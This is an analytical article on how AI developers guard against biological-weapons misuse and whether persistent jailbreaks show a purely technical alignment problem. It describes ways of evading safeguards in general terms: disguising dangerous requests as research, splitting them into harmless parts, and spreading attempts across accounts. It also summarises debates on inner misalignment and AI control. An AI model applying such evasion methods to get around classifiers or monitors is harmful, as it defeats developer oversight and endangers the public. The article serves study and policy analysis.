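# Jailbreaks of Undisputed AI Prohibitions and Whether They Show a Purely Technical Difficulty

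## How AI safeguards work and what a jailbreak is

Large language models are programs that learn from very large collections of text and then answer questions, write code or carry out tasks in response to a user's written request, called a prompt. Much of that text is science, and a model that can help a student with virology can in principle help someone make a weapon. Developers therefore forbid certain uses and build safeguards, which are technical measures to stop a model from giving prohibited help. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to give such help despite its safeguards.

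The ban on help with biological weapons is the clearest case, because hardly anyone disputes it and models are now capable enough for it to matter. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, judged in September 2026 that its Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, though it could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. Safeguards leave that ability in the model and control who can use it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released the same underlying model in June 2026 as both Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners, and Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use.

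### The path of a prohibited request

Suppose that a person without laboratory training asks a chatbot for step-by-step help in producing a dangerous virus. One safeguard, refusal training, is in place before the question arrives. The developer trains the model to decline prohibited requests and, nowadays, to withstand attempts to get round the refusal. The model can use the whole conversation when deciding whether to refuse, and this safeguard does well on developers' own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, reports that Astra without any other protection scored 0.998 out of 1 for safety on severe biological prompts. The weakness of refusal training is that developers also train the model to follow instructions, and Business Standard's *Explained* describes a jailbreak as exploiting the gap between those two aims.

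Developers therefore add classifiers to flag or block harmful exchanges. A classifier is either a separate model or a detector that reads the main model's internal signals. An input classifier examines the user's prompt. OpenAI scans every conversation in two stages. A fast model first decides only whether a message touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A slower reasoning model then sorts the flagged content by a taxonomy of threats and blocks what is high-risk. Prompts are hard to judge because innocent and malicious ones can look the same. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Sophisticated attackers know how to pass off a dangerous task as ordinary research.

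While the model writes its reply, another detector can watch its activations, the numbers that a neural network computes on the way to each word. OpenAI added this layer in July 2026, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). If the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. The reply then either resumes or ends. The detector's advantage is that it does not read the user's wording. But activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train a new detector for each one, and it reserves them for higher-risk uses. The company also monitors the written reasoning of its agents. That monitor is meant to catch agents that stray from their users' instructions, not users with bad intentions.

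An output classifier reads the model's reply. It can catch a dangerous answer to a question that looked harmless, but it can miss an answer that is dangerous only as part of a longer project. Its misses also seem to be correlated with those of the input classifier. On a deliberately hard set of biology cases, OpenAI found that its monitors for GPT-5.6 caught 87.7 per cent from the prompt, 89.7 per cent from the reply and 94.8 per cent overall. If "overall" means that at least one check caught the case, two independent checks would have missed about 1.3 per cent (0.123 × 0.103). The real system missed 5.2 per cent, four times as much, so in some exchanges both the prompt and the reply probably look harmless. OpenAI tries to limit this kind of overlap between the model's refusals and its classifiers by training them separately, so that a disguise that gets past one is less likely to get past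 the other.

If the request gets through all of that, the developer can still act against the account. OpenAI, which calls account enforcement "a coarse tool", sends accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. It may then tighten the blocking, withdraw access to its biology capabilities or ban the user. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so it can find and shut down successful attacks, a policy it defended in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. A developer can notice a pattern that builds up over weeks only at the account level, and by then the user may already have the answers. A determined user can also spread the work over several accounts, or reach the model through another company's app, where the developer may be unable to tell one end user from another.

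Every layer except refusal training runs on the developer's own computers, so it protects only a hosted model, which users reach over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Its developer can't switch on a classifier or close an account, and anyone who has the file can remove the refusals. *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies's talk about attacking models for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests them, reported real progress in defending hosted models and much less where attackers can alter the weights. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, put open-source models four to eight months behind the best proprietary ones. If that lag holds, an ability that needs guarding in a hosted model today will be downloadable within a year.

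### How testers measure a jailbreak

Jailbreaks vary widely in severity, and Anthropic separates them into three grades. A minor jailbreak gets a model to answer a request that is probably harmless and that the company blocks only as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak draws out one specific kind of dangerous help. A universal jailbreak is a single reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Each study sets its own threshold for "most", so two reports of a universal jailbreak may not describe equally serious findings.

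Developers look for these weaknesses by red teaming, which means making authorised attempts to defeat a system's safeguards to measure and improve them. Red teamers often have advantages that real attackers lack. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave four private organisations more than a month with the system, let them read the monitor's reasoning, and told them in real time how the classifiers had labelled each exchange. It also used over 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. Because of these advantages, a red team's success does not prove that an outsider could do the same as quickly, and its failure is fairly good evidence that the safeguards are strong.

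The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which it obtains prohibited help. This rate can depend heavily on which safeguards are switched on, as OpenAI's best automated cybersecurity attack on GPT-5.6 shows. With blocking off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0 per cent of a set of security tasks, against 83.6 per cent for the same model without the jailbreak, so the attack barely reduced the model's skill. With blocking on, the rate was 10.0 per cent, and it fell to zero after OpenAI added further mitigations. The zero applies only to that attack, and testers from the UK AI Security Institute found other universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of their work, often within hours.

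A low failure rate per attempt can also make a safeguard look stronger than it is. If a safeguard fails on average once in 500 tries and each try is independent, an attacker who makes 500 tries has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI allows for this in its tests of long conversations, where the model passes at a budget of *n* attacks only if it withstands all *n*. Account bans help by limiting the number of attempts an attacker can make.

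A published attack success rate applies only to the configuration tested and the date of the test. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* observes that most evaluations test the model but leave out access controls and monitoring after release. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that models' scores on its refusal test changed from one day to the next, evidence that developers keep adjusting the protections around a model after release.

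Any developer could lower the rate by blocking more requests, but this would cause more false refusals, which are legitimate requests that a safeguard blocks or passes to a weaker model. Anthropic deliberately accepts some false refusals. It sets its classifiers to trigger on requests that it knows are likely to be benign, and calls this extra blocking a "safety margin". The margin was at first so wide in biology that, when Fable 5 came out, Anthropic diverted almost every biology question to a less capable model.

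### One bad answer and a reusable method

Soon after that launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots and claimed to have drawn useful information from Fable 5 on subjects including chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems, since a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and provide meaningful assistance. The reply suited the company, but the distinction is real. Making a weapon is a long project, and OpenAI assumes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting across many steps. It therefore worries less about one answer that gets past one layer of safeguards than about a method that keeps working. An attacker who needs a new jailbreak for every step has to do the work of finding each one and risks a ban each time. With a universal jailbreak, most of the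 work is done once, at the start. Davies makes a similar distinction between a model that once produced something toxic and a recipe that consistently yields accurate, harmful information.

OpenAI offers this as a hypothesis, but a single answer could matter a great deal if it supplied the one step an attacker could not manage alone. In its threat model for cyberattacks, at least, the company prioritizes broadly reusable attacks but also tracks narrow failures that enable a consequential step.

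In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended both models for all users, then tested weaker models and found that they could identify the same flaws, so the jailbreak may have added little to what an attacker could already do. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic was judging its own product, although it reports that testers at the US Department of Commerce also thought the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

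Anthropic later published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that starts with this comparison. A jailbreak that takes the attacker no further than existing tools gets the lowest rating without further scoring. Otherwise, the rating rises with the number of tasks the method works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Business Standard reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has released the first version of a shared framework. This framework is also for cybersecurity, so it does not settle how to grade a jailbreak in biology.

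### From refusal training to layered systems

In 2022 and 2023, the first years of mass-market chatbots, developers relied mainly on refusal training. That changed in 2025, when OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* described monitors running at all times across its products, backed by human review and account suspensions, and Anthropic introduced its Constitutional Classifiers. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, it classified the system as "High" capability without definitive evidence of the risk, a precaution that NTI's *Risky Business* recommended as a model for other developers. Even so, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) noted that companies' safety frameworks listed refusal techniques and input and output monitoring without specifying which of them suited biological risks. Refusal training itself changed with GPT-5.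 OpenAI stopped training the model to sort users' intentions into good and bad and instead trained it to keep its answers safe, a method it calls "safe-completions". By 2026 OpenAI had added activation classifiers, and both companies were running programmes that gave vetted users looser limits.

All these layers depend on someone deciding what to forbid. OpenAI has a taxonomy of threats, and Anthropic trains its biology classifier on a set of rules it calls a constitution. The people who write such rules may disagree about what they should forbid. They may also agree completely and write the rule well, but still have a system that fails to recognise a disguised forbidden request. The user sees the same dangerous answer in both cases, so the answer alone does not show whether the safeguard failed because people disagreed about the rule or because they could not enforce it.

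## The argument that the difficulty is purely technical

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, named these two ways of going wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he divides the task of aligning AI with human values into two parts. The technical part is how to encode values or principles in a system so that it reliably does what it ought to do. The normative part is which values or principles to encode.

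The ban on help with biological weapons looks like a chance to study the technical part on its own. If nobody disputes the rule, failures to enforce it must have some other source. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. The prohibition is undisputed. Virtually all governments, developers and users accept its aim.
2. Developers seriously try to enforce it.
3. Enforcement keeps failing.
4. Disagreement does not cause a failure that persists where agreement is complete.
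5. Therefore, the difficulty is purely technical.

Similarly, a bridge can collapse even though everyone agreed that it should stand. The steel may have failed in a way that no engineer understood, but the builder may instead have skipped the inspections, the owner may have refused to pay for thicker steel, or nobody may have specified how heavy the lorries could be.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

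The premises do support the weaker conclusion that agreement is not enough for enforcement. A single rule that everyone accepts and developers fail to enforce would establish it, and premises 1 and 3 describe such a rule. Whatever the reason for the failure, it shows that governments and companies cannot ensure that a model refuses something just by agreeing that it should.

The strong conclusion, that the difficulty is purely technical, rests on elimination, which works only if the list of possible causes is complete and the evidence excludes all but one. Premise 4 rules out disagreement about the rule. At least three non-technical explanations remain: developers may not be trying hard enough, stricter enforcement may lose them too much business, or the rule's boundary may be unclear, so that nobody can say exactly which biology questions a model should refuse.

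Premise 2 is meant to exclude low effort, but "seriously" is vague. A company can spend a great deal on safeguards and still spend much less than the problem needs. It can also try hard until stricter blocking would drive away paying biologists, and then stop. In that case, premise 2 is true and commercial cost still explains the failures. None of the premises deals with the boundary.

The meaning of "agreement" also changes between premises 1 and 4. In premise 1, people agree about an aim. Premise 4 holds only if they agree about everything that enforcement depends on, including which requests fall under the ban and how many innocent users a safeguard may turn away. Two people can be equally horrified by biological weapons and still disagree about whether a model should help a vaccine developer whose identity it can't check. If an AI developer leaves a gap in its safeguards because of that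 disagreement, then disagreement has caused the failure even though the aim is undisputed.

### Three meanings of "technically hard"

Anyone who accepts the strong conclusion still has to say what "technical" means. It could mean that nobody knows a working method, that a known method costs too much, or that developers know a method and haven't used it.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the best reason to think that nobody knows a method. They point to an older and simpler problem, stopping an image classifier from mislabelling a picture after an attacker makes tiny changes to it. Researchers can state exactly what counts as success and how much the attacker may change, yet the problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. With language models, "harmful" has no formal definition and an attacker may type anything, so Rando and colleagues see little hope of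 solving the harder problem while the simpler one is unsolved. The image problem is a useful control case because vague rules and clashing values can't explain the failure there. But the missing method is a defence that withstands the worst attack anyone can devise. They also accept that layered defences have clearly protected users from harmful content, and that newer models may be harder to attack on average.

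A developer could prevent jailbreaks that elicit help with biological weapons by making its model refuse every question about biology, or by switching the model off. So "nobody knows a method" always means that nobody knows one that avoids an unacceptable loss of usefulness, and engineers alone can't say how much loss is acceptable. A vaccine laboratory and a biosecurity agency may disagree about that even if they agree completely about weapons. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (Millière 2025) describes defences that alter a model's internal workings to make it harder to attack, but that also greatly increase its refusals of harmless prompts. The size of this loss isn't fixed, though. Millière also reports that OpenAI trained its o1 model to reason about written safety policies before answering, and that early results showed both fewer failures to block harmful content and fewer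 false refusals.

Few people would call a weakness technical if developers know a way to reduce it and don't use it. Davies reported that his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. He attributed the difference to the company's dedicated investment in a narrow set of requests. At least some of the weakness against other kinds of harm therefore came from a choice about where to focus effort. Some of it may also reflect a tradeoff, since extending strict protection to every subject would block more legitimate requests. Whether a safeguard is unused or not yet invented matters for policy, because a law can only make a company install safeguards that exist.

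### A worked example with probabilities

The following example, whose starting numbers are invented, illustrates how much repeated failure should change someone's mind about its cause. Suppose that exactly one of three explanations is true: a technical limit (nobody knows an affordable method that works), low effort, or disagreement about the rule. Before looking at the record, an observer thinks them equally likely. The observer also estimates how probable persistent failure would be under each. The estimate for disagreement is low because so few people dispute this rule that their disputes would rarely cause lasting failure.

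Bayes' rule gives the updated probabilities. For each explanation, multiply its starting probability by the probability it assigns to what happened, then divide by the sum of those products for all three. For the technical limit:

(1/3 × 0.9) ÷ (1/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.2) = 0.9 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 0.47

| Explanation | Probability before | Probability of persistent failure if true | Probability after |
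|---|---|---|---|
| Technical limit | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| Low effort | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.42 |
| Disagreement | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.11 |

The evidence counts heavily against disagreement as the explanation, reducing its probability to a third of its starting value. It hardly distinguishes between the other two explanations, a technical limit and low effort, whose odds began even and are now 9 to 8.

More jailbreaks of the same kind would do little to distinguish the two explanations, because both neglected and unfixable safeguards keep failing. The observer needs a test whose likely result differs between them, such as whether safeguards still fail after a developer spends far more on them. Suppose that continued failure after heavy spending is four times as probable under a technical limit as under low effort. Seeing it would move the odds in favour of a technical limit from 9:8 to 9:2. If the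 failures stopped, the odds would move the other way. The actual evidence is mixed, since Davies credits investment for most of the improvement in safeguards but says that his team still jailbroke every model it tried.

The result also depends on which explanations the observer includes. If the observer adds an unclear boundary as a fourth explanation, gives persistent failure a probability of 0.9 under it, and starts all four at 0.25, the technical limit and the unclear boundary each end at 0.32, low effort at 0.29, and disagreement at 0.07. A purely technical explanation is now much less likely than not, although the evidence from the jailbreaks is the same. The example also assumes that only one cause operates, but in practice several can operate at once.

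### Jailbreaks as evidence about control

The post *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, on the forum LessWrong, comes close to the numbered argument. It considers only blatant cases, such as a request for a nerve agent recipe, and sets aside contested ones. A model trained on much of the internet can infer that people disapprove of such requests, and its training did not reward granting them. Companies also have strong commercial and regulatory reasons to stop jailbreaks, yet jailbreaks continue.

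The post infers that safety training taught models narrow cues for refusing but not the rule itself, which is a more specific conclusion than "the difficulty is technical". This is a form of inner misalignment, in which a system learns a different objective from the one its developers trained it for. The post argues against the view that capable models will pick up human values more or less by default.

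Some commenters objected that being fooled is different from having bad values. A model that believes a false story about why the user wants something has misjudged the facts, but its moral judgement may be sound. Others replied that many jailbreaks don't depend on a false belief. The weak conclusion holds in both cases, because the safeguard fails even though nobody disputes the rule.

The other objection is stronger. A commenter observed that every password-protected system has an input that opens it, namely the password. Passwords are still useful because the right one is hard to find. By the same reasoning, "enforcement keeps failing" should mean that attackers succeed with an amount of effort that real offenders could manage. A jailbreak that takes a team of specialists a week is still a failure, but it is much weaker evidence for a technical limit than one that a teenager finds in an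 afternoon.

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argue that AI is easy to control, and they deny that jailbreaks support the opposite view. Jailbreaks, they wrote, "are themselves an AI control method", because the user who jailbreaks a model is controlling it. The researcher Sam Marks answered them in a comment on Byrnes's *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023). Marks argued that a developer wants a model that will never do certain things whatever anyone types, so if a little pressure produces the forbidden behaviour, the developer has failed, even though the attacker has succeeded. Marks is right about a ban on weapons help, because the rule is meant to deny some users control and a jailbreak gives it to them.

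Pope and Belrose's point has more force against a different inference, from jailbreaks to AI systems that escape everyone's control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, comes close to making this inference. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* lists jailbreaks among the early signs that the technology is very hard to control, and states that "just a few words" can jailbreak every AI to date. Davies also found that every model is vulnerable, but the five hours of expert work on biological requests fit badly with "just a few words". In all these cases, a person was directing the model.

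### Whether the technical part can stand alone

In the numbered argument, the technical and normative parts are separable, so holding one fixed shows the other on its own. Gabriel doubts that they can be separated so cleanly. Under what he calls the "simple thesis", engineers could first solve the technical problem and then load whatever values people choose. His main reason for doubting this comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training a system to maximise a numerical reward. Such training has the same structure as moral theories on which people should maximise some good, above all utilitarianism. It fits less easily with rights and absolute limits, which forbid certain acts whatever the benefits. He notes that the most promising methods for adding such limits require engineers to specify them fully in advance and tend to enforce them only approximately.

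A ban on help with biological weapons is meant to be absolute. No developer wants a model to accept giving a terrorist a little help in exchange for giving students a great deal. If Gabriel is right, the ban may be hard to enforce partly because it is absolute, however many people accept it. He made this point cautiously in 2020, before chatbots reached the mass market. It also applies less to classifiers, which don't rely on the model's own training to enforce the ban.

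*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) takes up the same doubt and adds a practical reason for it. The cost and reliability of data vary by target, and this affects which methods are feasible. A developer that wants to stop insults has plenty of examples to train on. Genuine requests from people building biological weapons are presumably rare, so a developer has to guess what they would look like.

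Later writers have mostly sided with Gabriel. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the research, says that the separation helps narrow a paper's scope but obscures how the two parts interact. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) denies that alignment is merely an engineering problem or merely a search for the correct values. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) divides the task into four challenges: who has the authority to choose values, which values they choose, how values change over time, and whether engineers can realise them in a system. The paper's engineering challenge includes teaching a system the exceptions to a rule. Biological weapons are an attractive test case because near-universal agreement about them seems to settle everything except the engineering, but someone still has to decide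 to make an exception for the vaccine maker before an engineer can encode it.

Millière argues that the most effective and persistent jailbreaks exploit the conflict between a model's training to be helpful and its training to be harmless. A person can weigh the two duties and see that preventing a catastrophe matters more than being obliging, whereas a model, on his account, follows whichever trained tendency the prompt triggers most strongly. So a jailbreak can be a failure to reason about norms inside the model, even when everyone agrees about those norms.

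That complicates the meaning of "technical" but doesn't overturn the argument. Millière treats jailbreaks as part of the technical challenge, and his remedy, training models to reason about conflicting norms, is a job for engineers. His account fits less well when a request for help with a weapon looks like ordinary research, because the model may detect no conflict to resolve. Ranking harmlessness above helpfulness is easy once the model has recognised the request for what it is.

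Those disguised requests most concern Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists sceptical of safeguards built into models. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they called jailbreaks "potentially fixable" and said that misuse requiring no jailbreak was the deeper problem. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask concerns synthetic biology in general, so a model that could never help a bioterrorist would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. A year later, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they went further and argued that attempts to train models to refuse misuse are inherently brittle, because whether a capability is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks.

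If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a cleverer classifier reading the same text would not solve the problem, because the text doesn't show who is asking or why. A developer can get round part of this limit by verifying its users, but Narayanan and Kapoor would rather put the main defence at a later stage, where a weapon maker has to buy materials. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) replied that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. The reply seems fair for blatant requests, since someone who asks outright for instructions to make a weapon has supplied the context.

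Rando and colleagues consider the related suggestion that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than errors in image recognition, because a model should never produce certain outputs in any context. They answer that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that are each harmless on their own. Answering the outright request is a failure to enforce a clear rule, but people who all want the ban may disagree about whether a model should refuse one of the harmless-looking questions.

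## What it means for a prohibition to be undisputed

People can agree about biological weapons at three levels. They can agree on the aim that nobody should make or use them, on the rule that an AI model should give no meaningful help to anyone trying to do so, and on the verdict about whether a model may answer a particular user's question.

People can agree on the aim of a prohibition and still disagree about the rule. Someone may find biological weapons abhorrent and think a chatbot should answer any question a university library could, because refusing protects nobody. People who accept the same rule can also disagree on the verdict in a particular case, because they may read "meaningful" differently. If an unidentified student asks why some viruses spread more easily than others, one person would let the model answer because textbooks cover the subject, while another would first want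 to know who the student is. Premise 1 of the numbered argument concerns the aim, but a safeguard has to produce a verdict on each request.

### The aim in international law

The Biological Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1975, was the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), 189 states are parties and four more have signed without ratifying. Every permanent member of the Security Council is a party. The states outside include Israel, which has not signed, and Egypt and Syria, which have signed but not ratified, according to the treaty secretariat's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2025). Staying outside the Convention does not mean a state defends biological weapons,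 and all three have attended its meetings.

Article I of the treaty, as reprinted in National Academies Press' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, forbids biological agents only when their type or quantity has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The International Committee of the Red Cross therefore calls this part of the ban "not absolute" in *The Biological Weapons Convention*. The same culture of bacteria can be lawful in a vaccine plant and unlawful in a weapons programme. Article III forbids parties to help other states acquire the weapons, while Article X obliges them to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. A government that takes both articles seriously can't simply tell its scientists to keep quiet about pathogens,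 so someone has to judge the purpose in each case.

The parties have also never agreed on how to check compliance. The Convention has no formal verification regime, as NTI notes, and no international organisation to implement it. Its support unit has four staff. Parties are supposed to exchange annual reports on their laboratories, vaccine plants and disease outbreaks, but in one year only about three in five did, submitting 113 reports. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council.

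Verification returned to the agenda only in 2022, when a review conference set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference, said it had broken a 21-year deadlock. According to Richard Guthrie's *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026), the support unit counted 93.5 per cent of the draft text as green, meaning agreed, or yellow at the group's August 2026 session. But the passages on verification mostly concerned what future discussions might cover, and Bencini warned that the process could collapse without a deal. The United Nations' *Session Program* schedules the next session for 7 to 11 December 2026, the last before the group's mandate expires.

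Nobody in those talks was arguing for biological weapons. A dispute over how the UN investigates alleged use also leaves the ban itself unchallenged. In October 2026 Russia, China and 16 other countries asked the Secretary-General to review the investigation procedures, which have not changed since 1990, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism*, 2026). Governments that share an aim have disagreed for decades about how to enforce it, and their disagreement is one reason enforcement is weak. That counts against premise 4 if "agreement" means agreement on the aim alone.

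The Convention binds states, but a person trying to jailbreak a chatbot is more likely to be a private individual. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) fills much of that gap. It requires all states to refrain from supporting private groups or individuals who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also pass and enforce laws that prohibit such people from making or acquiring the weapons, and prohibit anyone from assisting or financing the attempt. The Council adopted the resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which makes it binding on every UN member, including those that have not joined the Convention.

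Neither text mentions AI. A law against assisting a weapon maker plainly covers an accomplice who knows the plan, but it is much less clear whether it covers a company whose model has answered a stranger's question. The rule for AI therefore has to come from elsewhere, and at present it comes largely from the developers.

### The rule in developers' policies

Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the American think tank RAND, said "we can all agree" that AI models should not be available for making a bioweapon. AI companies' published policies for users are a way to check this, and they differ more than her remark suggests. The comparison below covers Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and, from two leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek's *Terms of Use* (2026) and Alibaba's *Model Governance*,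 which applies to its Qwen models.

| Developer | Clause on biological weapons | Exceptions | Clause on sexual abuse imagery of children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bans designing, making, acquiring, testing or planning to deploy them, and altering agents to change traits such as lethality | Adjusted safeguards for approved life scientists; tailored terms for some governments | Bans it, including AI-generated material |
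| OpenAI | Bans weapons development, procurement or use, "including conventional weapons or CBRNE" | Case by case, for approved partners | Bans it "whether or not any portion is AI generated" |
| Google | Doesn't name them; bans content that facilitates terrorism or illegal activities | Educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds, or a public benefit that outweighs the harm | Bans content relating to child sexual abuse |
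| DeepSeek | Doesn't name them; bans instructions for crimes, support for terrorism, and dangerous uses with serious effects on health or society | None in its rules of conduct | Bans content that exploits or harms minors |
| Alibaba | Doesn't name them; bans promoting violence or terrorism | None listed for this ban | Bans creating, distributing or promoting it |

OpenAI's abbreviation stands for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. In the separate rules for its chatbot, *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, Google addresses the subject more directly by telling Gemini not to produce "guides for building weapons". Google admits that getting the model to follow these guidelines is "tricky", partly because users can phrase a request in limitless ways.

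Even without a specific clause, DeepSeek's general ban on instructions for crimes should cover making weapons of mass destruction, because Resolution 1540 obliges every state to outlaw their private manufacture. The app's behaviour also suggests that DeepSeek prohibits such help. The Wall Street Journal and outside safety experts tested the app in the weeks after it first became popular worldwide. It was easier than its American rivals to coax into discussing dangerous subjects, but it still refused direct requests to explain how to make these weapons.

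The differences in wording do affect which requests are allowed. Anthropic bans any work to adjust how lethal or transmissible an agent is, without mentioning purpose. Read literally, this would cover weakening a virus to make a vaccine, which the Convention plainly allows. Anthropic lets scientists apply for adjusted safeguards in such cases. Google's written policy allows it to set aside any of its bans when the public benefit is large enough. A biologist with an unusual request could get a different answer from each company even if their staff agree entirely about weapons.

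The companies also divide responsibility differently. DeepSeek's *Open Platform Terms of Service* (2026), which cover businesses that build products on its models, describe the service as "neutral" technology and make those businesses responsible for regulating their users, though DeepSeek keeps the right to filter content itself. A company can thus hold that nobody should get help with a weapon but that others are mainly responsible for preventing it.

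### Doubts about withholding information

Some people accept the aim but doubt that a model's refusals do much to achieve it, because the information is available elsewhere, in journals and textbooks, and because information was never the main obstacle. Guerra, who supports safeguards, grants much of this. She said that getting information out of a model is "one small step", after which an attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, and release it. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defence at those later stages.

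Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to attempt an attack and only 10 have the skill and materials to finish. Laboratory work stops the other 990, so it is by far the largest barrier. If all 10 already know everything the model could tell them, a refusal stops nobody. If 5 of the 10 depend on the model, a refusal halves the number of successful attacks. Whether withholding information is worthwhile therefore depends on how many of the people who could get past the laboratory barrier need the model's help, and can't be judged from the size of that barrier alone.

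A model may also make the laboratory work itself easier. A capable model can look at a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong, which a textbook can't do. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background, which implies that the number able to finish would rise above 10. So the objection that the information is already public was stronger when models mostly repeated their training text, though it still holds for facts that any student can look up.

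The argument that the information is available elsewhere also has a newer form, in which the other source is another model. Guerra's team tested several open-weight models, found them comparable in capability to the leading models, and found it "pretty trivial and low-cost" to remove their safeguards. A user refused by one company can download a substitute. This weakens the case for any single company's refusals, though a delay of some months before a capability becomes downloadable still has some value. The availability of substitutes is a poor argument against the general rule, because if every developer answered on the grounds that the others did, the information would be available everywhere with no better justification.

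Guerra's own reply is to make each step towards an attack harder. RAND's strategy combines stronger safeguards and managed access with screening of orders for synthetic DNA, early detection of misuse, and the ability to trace an attack to its source. She expects model safeguards to stop a lone actor at best, not a state with a weapons programme. On this view, refusals are insufficient, but the doubters are wrong to infer from this that they are useless.

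The disagreement is mostly about facts, and better evidence could in principle settle it, but that evidence is hard to get. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that scientists have no consensus on how much risk AI poses in biology. Guerra points out in the same article that nobody can run the decisive test of watching someone build a weapon. People who share every relevant value may therefore keep disagreeing about how much a model should withhold. If some value open research more and accept a greater risk for it, the disagreement is also normative.

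### Whose disagreement counts

A prohibition can be undisputed in the sense that matters here even though attackers reject it altogether. The Irish Times cites University of Cambridge research on Boko Haram, a militant group that has used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other systems for purposes including the design of explosive devices. Its members presumably don't accept that an AI company should stop them. But if a rule counted as disputed whenever someone wanted to break it, the law against murder would be disputed too, and premise 1 would be false of every prohibition anyone has needed to enforce.

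A prohibition is undisputed if the people who write it, build the safeguards and decide how strict they should be agree on it. Boko Haram has no say in where Anthropic sets a classifier's threshold. It can only search for weaknesses, so its hostility makes the prohibition harder to enforce without making it disputed. Successful jailbreaks don't show that a prohibition is disputed either, since much of the published evidence comes from red teams whose members want it to hold.

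Governments are a harder case because they make the rules and might also break them. A state could join the Convention and keep a secret weapons programme, and without verification other states might not find out. The 189 memberships therefore show what governments will defend in public, which may differ from what they want. The public position is mostly enough for premise 1, because a government that hides its programme can't openly lobby AI companies to help with biological weapons, though it could resist strict checks while giving some other reason.

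### When the prohibited thing is an object

Sexual abuse imagery of children is the other standard example of something that nearly everyone wants AI models to refuse. All five developers in the table explicitly ban content that exploits children, and all but DeepSeek name sexual abuse. Only Anthropic and OpenAI mention biological weapons. Unlike weapons knowledge, the imagery is itself illegal in many countries, so applying the law to an image of a real child doesn't require working out what its owner plans to do with it.

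Much of the enforcement against known images works by comparison. Once a person has confirmed that a picture is illegal, a computer can derive a digital fingerprint from it, a short code that stays similar if someone resizes or recompresses the file. A company can then check new uploads against a list of these codes. A person has already judged the picture, so the software only has to match it. If an altered copy gets through, the failure is about as purely technical as possible, because everyone agrees on the aim, the rule and the judgment that the picture is illegal.

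A biology answer has no fixed form to match against a fingerprint, because the same knowledge can be expressed in many ways. Screening DNA orders is closer to fingerprint matching, and part of the defence can go there partly because the screening company has a definite sequence to examine and a customer to identify.

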